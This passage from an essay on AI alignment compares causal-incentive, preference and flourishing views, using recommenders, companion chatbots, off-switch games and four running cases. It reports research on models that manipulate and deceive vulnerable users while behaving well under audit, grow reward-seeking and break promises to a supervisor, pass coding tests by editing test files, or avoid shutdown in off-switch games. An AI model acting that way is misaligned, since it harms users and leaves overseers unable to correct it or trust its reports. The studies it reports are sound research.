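When the user's tastes are held at their default, the original narrowing feed scores 9, below the varied feed. The more enjoyable narrowing feed has the highest score, 11, so the recommender chooses it. Her tastes narrow just as much as before, even though narrowing them no longer raises the score.

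### What the method leaves in place

The same thing happened when Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific objectives in a simulation. Neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary scoring, but none stopped it. They did so without much loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed tastes somewhat.

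The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do it much harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. This seems less likely for someone who gets most of her news from one feed than for someone who reads several newspapers. Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, though a single bad outcome can show that it isn't.

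Experiments also usually can't measure a path-specific score more than one step ahead. Suppose today's feed affects whether the user comes back tomorrow. The score should count the clicks from tomorrow's visit but not the visit's effect on her tastes. To calculate it, a researcher would need the clicks from a user who came back and the tastes the same user would have had if she had done whatever the default feed led her to do. No experiment can produce both at once. A simulation can, but its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated user matches a real one.

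Someone must also decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a complicated ethical decision, and drawing a diagram doesn't make it easier. In their simulation, they protected tastes but not loyalty, because they thought it was fine for a recommender to build loyalty by giving good service. A critic of the companion app in case C might well disagree.

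The company can also bring the incentive back without changing the training objective. In the simulation, networks survived based on their path-specific scores. If a company trained its recommender on those scores but then compared several versions by real clicks and kept the winner, it would again be selecting for recommenders that change their users.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) followed up this work in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by comparing eight objectives for systems whose users can change. All had flaws. Some allowed undesirable influence, and others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with those that judge an outcome by the preferences a person would have had without the AI.

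One of their examples, adapted from Parfit, is a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he doesn't pursue it. An assistant that scores itself by his present ambition would push him into poetry, which he would come to hate. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but its plan still causes it.

Optimising for a fixed record of someone's tastes can also lock those tastes in. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when developers record what he likes. A system that maximises those recorded preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he later loses interest, it will act to revive his interest.

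Another idea is to stop a system from looking ahead, so that it can't plan to change anyone. In case B, a recommender that counts only today's clicks picks the varied feed over the original narrowing feed, by 5 to 4, but picks the more enjoyable narrowing feed over the varied one, by 6 to 5. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns clicks today but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead would take that loss into account, and they report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

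In more recent work, AI agents use the diagrams themselves. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task, consults it before acting and revises it along the way. Writing down the consequences of its options is meant to lead the agent to avoid the harmful ones. This differs from the original use because the agent now draws the arrows that an outside auditor was supposed to check.

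### Whether trained models follow the reward

A diagram describes what an ideal score-maximiser would do. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and notes that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. A real model might never discover that changing its users raises its score, or it might have learned to pursue something other than its score.

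In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an audit that sampled ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that an incentive to win approval can lead a chatbot to manipulate users, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

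In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) studied a more general tendency, reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will behave identically to one whose goal is to help users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

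Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given ordinary coding tasks. If each copy used the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

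They applied this method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without its safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. When the documents set users against leadership, or either against the EU law, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

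Code style is trivial, so they also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In this test, the documents gave opposing preferences to the grader and OpenAI's leadership, rather than to the grader and users. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

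Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The method was also least reliable where users were concerned. When the researchers tested it on a model they had trained to please users, the model still slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to how they trained the model rather than to the measurement, and they may be right.

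None of these models tried to change a user's tastes or beliefs. The results still matter here because the causal test assumes that a system will do whatever raises its score, and o3 fit that assumption more closely as its training continued. If a model like this believed that its grader rewarded long conversations, we would have good reason to worry about what it would do when a user tried to leave.

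### Intending without a mind

In ordinary speech, using someone implies doing it on purpose. A recommender may have no purposes, so accusing it of using anyone is odd. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) tries to avoid this problem by defining intention by what a system would do if circumstances were different. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

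Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys someone else's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

In the notation above, a system that takes action *a* intends *Z*(*a*) if *U*(*b*, *Z*(*a*)) ≥ *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)) for some other action *b*. When an agent has several reasons for its action, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make the other action as good, which excludes side effects.

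In case B, a recommender that maximises total clicks intends to narrow its user's tastes. If her tastes were going to narrow anyway, it would choose the varied feed, which would get 5 clicks now and 9 later, a total of 14 against the narrowing feed's 13. When the narrowing feed is more enjoyable, a recommender with a path-specific objective chooses it without intending to narrow her tastes. The varied feed would score 10 whatever happened to her tastes, which is less than the narrowing feed's 11, so the narrowing is a side effect, like the damage to the car.

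Ward and colleagues proved that intention, as they define it, has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. The outcome must lie on a path from the decision to the utility. The two still differ because an incentive depends on what an optimal system would gain, whereas an intention is a particular system's reason for acting as it did.

The definition covers only direct intent. A man who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it does not, under this definition, intend to kill the passengers. Most people would still blame him for their deaths, and users may likewise blame a recommender that changes them as a side effect.

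Ward and colleagues test for intentions without looking inside a system, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later used this definition of intent to build benchmarks of language models' intentions.

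The method can also give a strange answer. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added to the prompt that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But perhaps GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the prompt named the explosive, or perhaps the name made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Changing a prompt to guarantee one outcome can also change other things.

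Many researchers doubt that such a definition captures intention. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), there is still no consensus on how to define intention formally. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually assume animals are driven to feed, flee, fight and mate, but that nobody has a comparable list for language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with the old attempts to teach language to apes, and advises caution with mental terms when experiments can't establish the mental state.

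Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects to machine agency in general. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer that reads 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer, and a wrong reading is a fault rather than a mistake on the thermometer's part. Keshet argues that the output of language models likewise has meaning only for people, and that the models can't make commitments or own their actions, so responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

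On the other side, *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends ascribing intentions even to systems that learn by trial and error and can't predict the effects of their actions. It draws on a folk definition that psychologists have tested, in which someone intends a result if their attitude toward that result brought it about.

The causal test can be applied without settling this dispute. If Keshet is right, the recommender in case B intends nothing, but its developers still chose a score that rises when its users' tastes narrow. The diagram helps show what those developers are responsible for. Intention matters more for assigning blame and for calling something manipulation, since one four-part account of manipulation lists intent separately from incentive.

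### The causal test on the four cases

In case A, the verdict depends on what the care robot is rewarded for. If it earned a reward for every dose the patient took, a causal path would run from its reminders, through her willingness to take the drug, to its reward, and it would have an incentive to wear her down. The Nao robot seems to pass because it works from figures that the overseer entered, and those figures don't improve when she gives in. But for a robot with the dose-based reward, the test can't distinguish explaining what the drug does from nagging her until she swallows it, because both use the same path.

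The recommender in case B fails this test if it maximises long-run clicks, whether or not its user enjoys the result. Adding her enjoyment to the declared goals satisfied Lindner and Bentzen's rule, but it makes no difference here unless it changes the objective the system optimises. With a path-specific objective, the recommender passes even if it keeps narrowing her tastes.

Case C fails if the companion chatbot's developers trained it to lengthen conversations, because its reward then depends on her decision to stay. If it only picked up clingy goodbyes from human writing, it has no incentive to make her stay, so it passes even though it says the same words. An outsider can't tell from a transcript which of these happened. An operator could also have told it to keep users talking. When Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it answered a question about breakfast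 by hinting at a long yellow fruit. In a separate run, where the user's question already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. By their definition, an instruction can give a chatbot an intention that its training never rewarded.

In case D, whether the assistant that writes personal messages passes the test depends on the time span its reward covers. If the reward is based on whether the user likes each draft, her growing reliance on the assistant isn't on the causal path to the reward, so the assistant passes unless it flatters her into liking a bad draft. If the reward is based on how often she comes back, the assistant has an incentive to make her rely on it, so it fails. She would get the same message under either reward and might be equally pleased with it.

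## Doing what people want or would endorse

The causal test flags a language tutor even though its pupils want to be taught, and most people would give that wish more weight than the causal diagram. On the preference view, an AI serves a person by advancing her own preferences rather than someone else's idea of what is good for her.

### The case for preferences

Part of the case for doing what people want is that we learn about them from their choices. If the patient in case A refuses a medicine that leaves her too drowsy to read, we learn something about her that isn't in her health record. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes the more general point that people can't necessarily put their values and needs into words, so he wants machines that respond to those values and needs "whatever they are".

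The other part is about authority, since people disagree about what makes a life good and an assistant with millions of users would spread its maker's answer. Even *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports flourishing, leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define it. Suppose an assistant refuses on moral grounds to buy meat for a user. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), this doesn't coerce her if she can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant. If she could do neither, she would lose a freedom because of a moral view she may not share.

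One objection is that people want things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes. Defenders reply that a craving is only one preference among many. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says preferences "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future", so a smoker's wish to see her grandchildren grow up counts too. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he adds that people don't want to become enfeebled in the long run. A machine that served their preferences would take that into account.

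On this broad reading, a list of bad cravings doesn't refute the view. But nobody can observe preferences that broad, so a developer has to choose what to treat as evidence of them.

### Gabriel's six targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI might follow. To see how they differ, suppose a woman tells her AI assistant, "Cancel everything on Saturday so I can work." Her calendar shows a grocery delivery, a lunch with friends and a promise to help a neighbour move house.

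| Target | The AI does | On Saturday, the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | cancels everything, including the groceries |
| Expressed intentions | what she means | cancels the lunch and the neighbour but keeps the delivery, which takes none of her time |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour suggests she prefers | clears the day and lines up a TV series, which is how she has spent her other free Saturdays |
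| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | cancels nothing, because her boss has extended the deadline in an e-mail she hasn't read |
| Interests | what is objectively best for her | clears the day and blocks her work files too, because she has barely slept for a month |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | keeps her promise to the neighbour and cancels the rest |

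Gabriel found a problem with each of the first five. Following instructions literally can go badly, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can rest on mistakes. Behaviour is hard to interpret, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices, and it gives little evidence of what people would want in rare situations such as emergencies. People also reveal preferences for things that harm them, or for controlling how others live. Better information doesn't remove all of these problems, since a fully informed person can still want to hurt herself or someone else. And a wrong act, such as theft, can sometimes be in a person's interest.

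He therefore favoured values, because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with limits on what an AI may do for her. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to use. It proposes defining values as the criteria people apply when they choose, except those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people about choices they have actually made.

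The preference view draws on the first four rows of the table. A sensible assistant would also mention the e-mail and ask the woman what she wants to do. Researchers in one branch of AI try to explain why a machine would have a reason to ask.

### Why an uncertain machine asks first

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that represents what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot only assigns probabilities to its possible values and updates them as it watches her act. Both get more reward if the robot finds out what she wants, which gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach without specific instructions to do so.

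In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this idea to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that would give the person utility *U*, which could be negative. It can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. Waiting yields *U* if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she stops it.

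In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks her utility from the booking could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

- If Rob books at once, the expected utility is 10, the midpoint of the range.
- If Rob does nothing, it is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel and says yes, in which case her utility averages 30. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. The expected utility is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

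Asking is worth 8 more than booking because Alice's "no" removes all the outcomes below zero. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value. If Alice always says yes when *U* is at least zero and no when it is negative, Δ is never below zero. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the action might help her and might also harm her.

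Rob therefore doesn't need a separate rule about obeying Alice. Her answer is evidence about what Rob is trying to maximise, so disabling the off switch would discard that evidence.

### When the reason to defer runs out

Rob gains less by asking as it becomes more confident, and would gain nothing if it were certain. In Neth's second example, Rob thinks Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more.

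This matters because people make mistakes. Suppose Alice is equally likely to give the wrong answer whatever the stakes. In the first example, asking is better until she is wrong about 31% of the time. In the second, Rob should book without asking once she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can choose the right action and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

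For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they derived

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices track what is good for her. The second term is large when the robot's best guess strongly favors or opposes the action and she is likely to overrule it. A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure, because it would then be of little use to the person.

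An AI may fail to defer to a person even when that person is careful. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that an AI with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that a programmer's error in the range of rewards the system considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Neth adds that a system built to give extra weight to worst cases might rationally prefer not to learn what Alice thinks. Alice may also be unable to say which option she prefers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for people who can't compare two options, perhaps because they judge them by several standards at once.

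A defender of the preference view can accept some of this. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. They still recommend erring on the side of obedience, because the robot may be wrong about her preferences. But the hotel example quantifies Wright's worry that such a machine respects a person's choice only while that makes her life go better. Rob stops asking at an error rate that many people would exceed.

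*The Oversight Game* (2025) credits AssistanceZero, a system published the same year, with the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero helped players in the video game Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player who wants to build a castle will probably still want one after the assistant has laid some bricks, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may want different things a year later.

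### Preferences that the system can change

In the original assistance game, the person's objective, θ, never changes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the person knows her objective. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 work on influenceable rewards lets θ change over time, including through the AI's actions. An action can then be good by the standards of one version of a person and bad by those of another, so someone has to decide which version's standards to use.

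In their opening example, a woman with health problems asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

One option is to score an AI's actions at each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues applied this to an example in which an AI can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first dose of conspiracy content scores −100 because Bob dislikes it. Every later dose scores +100 because by then he is a believer. The total reaches +100 by the third dose, so under this scoring the best policy is to convert him.

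Developers might instead trust the later self, who has seen how things turned out. If the assistant maximises the woman's final satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly but feeling truly satisfied and free of guilt, which would have horrified her earlier self. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this option, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering them or hiding information.

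Judging by what the earlier self wanted protects her original request, but it can lock people into their old preferences, as with Bob's recorded tastes. A therapy chatbot that recorded a user's approval of his unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Following the earlier self's wishes can also change people, as the case of Derek the would-be poet showed.

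A cautious developer could try to satisfy every self. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if each version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. The developer then picks one of these policies such that no switch to another would suit some selves better without suiting others worse. This would permit a tutor whose pupil is glad of the lessons both before and after. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The assistant couldn't order the fast food either, because the woman's earlier self would object. But doing nothing favors the earlier self here, because it gives her exactly what she asked for.

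Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister or influence that seems welcome. If Bob had disliked classical music and then come to love it, few people would think he needed rescuing. We judge that change differently from a sinister one, but his scores before and after don't include our judgment, so the mathematics can't determine which self's preferences should take priority.

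They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. That seems right about friends, but a friend usually knows how the wishes changed and rarely earns money from the change.

### Wanting little, and thinking again

Preferences can be a poor guide even when no AI has influenced them. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. Philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. For example, a widower who has given up on hearing from his daughter might say that all he wants in the evenings is his chatbot. An assistant that learned from his words and habits would never suggest that he ring her. It would still pass the causal test, because it had no part in lowering his hopes.

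*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, partly for this reason. But it would be a mistake to discount every modest wish. A prisoner might ask for a plain dinner because he expects nothing better, but a monk might ask for the same dinner because he prefers it.

The usual reply is that a preference counts if the person would endorse it on reflection, knowing the relevant facts and how she came to have it. The widower might realize he wants to see his daughter if he learned that she has been asking after him, whereas the monk would still prefer his own dinners after learning about others. This explains why the monk's wish deserves more weight than the widower's without appealing to an outsider's idea of a good life.

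Asking what someone would want if she knew more works best when her preference rests on a mistake. But many changes in preference don't correct a mistake. Someone may practise an art in order to appreciate it, or drift slowly from one way of life to another. Her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so the question doesn't tell an assistant which to follow.

An AI can also steer the reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a language model that leads users through a dialogue to help them work out what they value. The method assumes that people often form preferences while reflecting rather than beforehand. If so, whoever designs the dialogue influences the preferences they form. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival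 rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two carry the same information. Any question about what someone wants must be worded in some way, and that wording could affect the answer.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one form of this danger "preference laundering", in which a system shifts a user's wishes toward its own ends over many conversations and then appears to serve those wishes. After such treatment, the woman with the fast food could pass a test of reflective endorsement, because she would sincerely approve of how her assistant had helped her relax about her diet.

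Lang (2025) addressed the same worry in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, which defends advisors built around a person's own aspirations. Queloz had warned that those with more power could use such advisors to manipulate their users. Lang answered that the design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. But a company that profits from interfering has a reason not to honour it.

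No one reflects free of all influence, but some endorsements deserve more trust than others. A user's approval carries more weight if she knows how the system changed her, and if she has talked it over with someone who gains nothing from her answer.

Kanwal and Tran want developers to regulate how an AI affects the development of people's preferences, so that changes in those preferences stay coherent, grounded in fact, free of manipulation and open to reflective endorsement. This seems a better target than a fixed list of wants. It also implies that preferences aren't a sufficient guide, because a developer can't apply the standard without some independent idea of manipulation.

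### From preferences to the role of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. It criticises four assumptions it calls "preferentist": that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

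Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that people build their preferences from values and reasons, and that sometimes the values don't add up to a ranking. A woman choosing between a job abroad and living near her parents may not prefer either, and a single score for each option would hide that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality in those tasks.

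A general assistant is harder because it works across many tasks. If developers give it a separate reward for each kind of request and it adds up those rewards over time, it has an incentive to steer the user toward requests that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks outcomes within a given sequence of requests but not across different sequences. It would then do each task well, with no preference about which tasks it got. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

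Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe their own methods. The people who rate a model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. These are standards for a good assistant, not reports of what the raters want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make such standards the explicit target and have everyone affected negotiate them. On their account, a good assistant admits that it may be wrong about what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it stays neutral and helps her decide. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when they conflict, and lets those values change in acceptable ways. If she is angry and wants to hurt someone, it may try to talk her out of it.

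This account gives an assistant a reason not to soothe the woman out of her diet, even if she would thank it later. But the hard part is still deciding what counts as "acceptable ways". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to negotiation, and the outcome will depend on who takes part.

*Position* (2026), a reply that urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations, presses this point. It agrees that matching preferences is a mistake, but warns that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. It calls for objective minimum standards that no one can bargain away, and admits that they would exclude a vast array of actual preferences. Whoever writes these standards would then need the authority that the preference view was meant to deny to developers.

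Other recent work looks for something richer than preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick" models of value for both institutions and AI. In practice, though, most widely deployed systems still assume that matching people's preferences means matching their values, according to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current ways of fine-tuning language models treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

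### How the preference view judges the four cases

In case A, reminding the patient passes this test, and so does accepting her refusal. If she knows what the drug does and would rather be able to read, the robot should stop reminding her, even if her health suffers somewhat. If she has misunderstood the risk, the robot can serve her informed preferences by explaining it. An assistance-game robot would be less dependable. If it was confident about the drug and judged her prone to error, it might calculate that asking her would gain nothing. It could then hide the pill in her yogurt, unless it had also learned how much she would mind.

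The verdict in case B depends on whether we use the user's earlier or later preferences. When she liked history, she would have objected to the recommender narrowing her tastes, but now that she watches only cooking, she would not. Asking what she would endorse on reflection gives a more useful answer. If she learned that the system had narrowed her tastes to get more clicks and still approved, it would be hard to say it had misused her, but few recommenders give users the chance to learn this.

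Case C fails when judged by the user's instructions or intentions, because the user said goodbye and meant it. Revealed preferences give the opposite result. A system that learned only from how long people stayed could conclude that they wanted the manipulative farewells, even though most who wrote back still wanted to leave. A developer who treats time in the app as evidence of what users want would be learning from the effect of the manipulation.

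The assistant in case D does what the user asks, means and repeatedly chooses, so it meets the first three standards in Gabriel's list. It might fail only on whether the user would endorse its help on reflection. The few users who said they regretted the messages did so after sending them, when it was too late to help. Some developers' rules on reliance use a similar test, whether the user would endorse relying on the AI if she thought about it. To apply this test, the assistant would have to ask the user, before writing the next message, whether she wanted help finding her own words, and accept her answer if she said no.

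## Promoting human flourishing

Judging an AI system by human flourishing means considering how well its users' lives go. An assistant can do what a person asks and harm nobody, yet leave that person no better off. For example, a widower who wants to talk only to his chatbot in the evenings gets a patient listener, and the chatbot breaks no safety rule, but his life would probably go better if he called his daughter.

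Doctors already work to a similar standard. In *Positive Alignment*, Ruben Laukkonen and fifteen co-authors, some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, note that doctors should promote health as well as prevent disease. People also go to doctors and lawyers for advice they couldn't have thought of themselves, but they still make the final decision.

Laukkonen and his co-authors argue that a list of forbidden harms will always be incomplete. Developers find that a model flatters people or confidently states falsehoods, train it to stop, and wait for the next problem. Such a list also contains values that nobody has defended. For example, an assistant that refuses to help build a bomb may help make a factory farm more efficient, although many people think factory farming is wrong.

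However, people agree about harm more easily than about the good life. Almost everyone thinks an assistant shouldn't help with a poisoning, but far fewer would agree on whether it should encourage a user to marry, pray or change careers. *Positive Alignment* accepts this and proposes to add to safety work rather than replace it.

### VanderWeele's domains

Several AI benchmarks take their account of flourishing from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He defines it as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good" and divides it into five domains:

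- being happy and satisfied with one's life
- health of body and mind
- a sense that one's life has a purpose
- good character, which includes giving up some happiness now for more later
- close relationships.

VanderWeele chose these five domains because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, according to *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025). People mostly want money for what it brings, but he added financial and material stability as a sixth domain because it helps them keep the other five. *Vitality Revisited* describes the Secure Flourish questionnaire, which covers all six domains in 12 items. VanderWeele doesn't think the list is complete. He says only that each domain is arguably part of what we mean by flourishing, as *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* reports.

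Flourishing differs from pleasure because happiness is only one of its domains. New parents may sleep badly and enjoy little of their week, yet have more purpose and closer relationships. Flourishing also differs from getting what one wants, because health and character count even for someone who doesn't care about them. A man who bullies his staff and feels fine about it is still doing badly in the domain of character. *Longitudinal associations between domains of flourishing* notes that earlier measures focused on psychological wellbeing, so they could miss virtue and physical health.

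Under VanderWeele's theory, the widower lacks a close relationship even if he has stopped wanting one. But his questionnaire measures whether people are content with their friendships and relationships, so it may not detect this lack. The widower might sincerely say he is content because he expects so little. The theory therefore avoids the problem of adaptive preferences better than the questionnaire does.

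Philosophers also disagree about why these things are good. *Positive Alignment* groups their theories into four families, which base a good life on pleasure, on satisfied desires, on things that are good whether or not anyone wants them, or on the development of human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. Laukkonen and his co-authors decline to choose among the four and expect them to support one another. For example, a person's courage may help her reach a goal, which satisfies a desire and brings her pleasure.

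The four theories often support the same advice. But suppose a retired engineer is happy doing crosswords all day and wants nothing else. The first two theories give an assistant no reason to suggest anything more, while the fourth gives it a reason to encourage him to use his other talents. A developer who combines all four theories still has to decide what the assistant should do when they conflict.

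### What *Positive Alignment* proposes

*Positive Alignment* compares AI safety with psychology, which focused on illness for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists learned to diagnose depression, but they couldn't learn from their measures what a good life was. Positive psychologists later took up that question, and some studies found that their methods also reduced psychiatric symptoms.

To explain how the same thing might happen in AI, Laukkonen and his co-authors borrow the idea of an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into. They treat the system as a marble rolling over a landscape where some hollows represent bad patterns of behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation. Safety training builds hills around those hollows, which keeps the marble out but leaves it rolling around a wide plain of behaviour that is merely "not unsafe". Positive alignment would add hollows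 that represent good behaviour. A model that had settled into helping people think clearly would avoid flattery without a rule against it.

This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from human patients. A model might also settle into a pattern that looks like care but isn't. For example, a model trained to sound warm and wise could become very good at flattering people who like those qualities.

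The training proposals cover each stage of building a model:

- **Data.** Developers already remove toxic text. They would also add more examples of people cooperating and reasoning about ethics, from many cultures, and build filters that can tell moral depth from politeness.
- **Training after the first stage.** Separate rewards for traits such as honesty and helpfulness would replace a single score. Records of very long interactions would help a model learn when to resist a passing wish that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goals.
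- **Memory.** An assistant would remember a user's projects and considered values, and give them more weight than her impulsive requests.
- **Evaluation.** A test would count help as successful if the user finished her task and also became more able to do it alone.

Most of these are directions for research, and some would give an assistant a lot of influence over its user. *Positive Alignment* therefore requires that users define their own conception of the good. One user might choose an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might authorise hers to hold her to her goals, like the woman who told her assistant to refuse any later request for junk food. The paper distinguishes such "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals.

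User authorship partly answers the charge of paternalism, but it doesn't settle whether the author is the woman who gave that instruction or her later self, who wants the junk food. The retired engineer might choose to spend his life doing crosswords. An assistant that accepted this would be following his preferences, and if it overruled him, he wouldn't really be the author. The proposal works best for people who struggle to keep to their goals, as most people probably do at some time.

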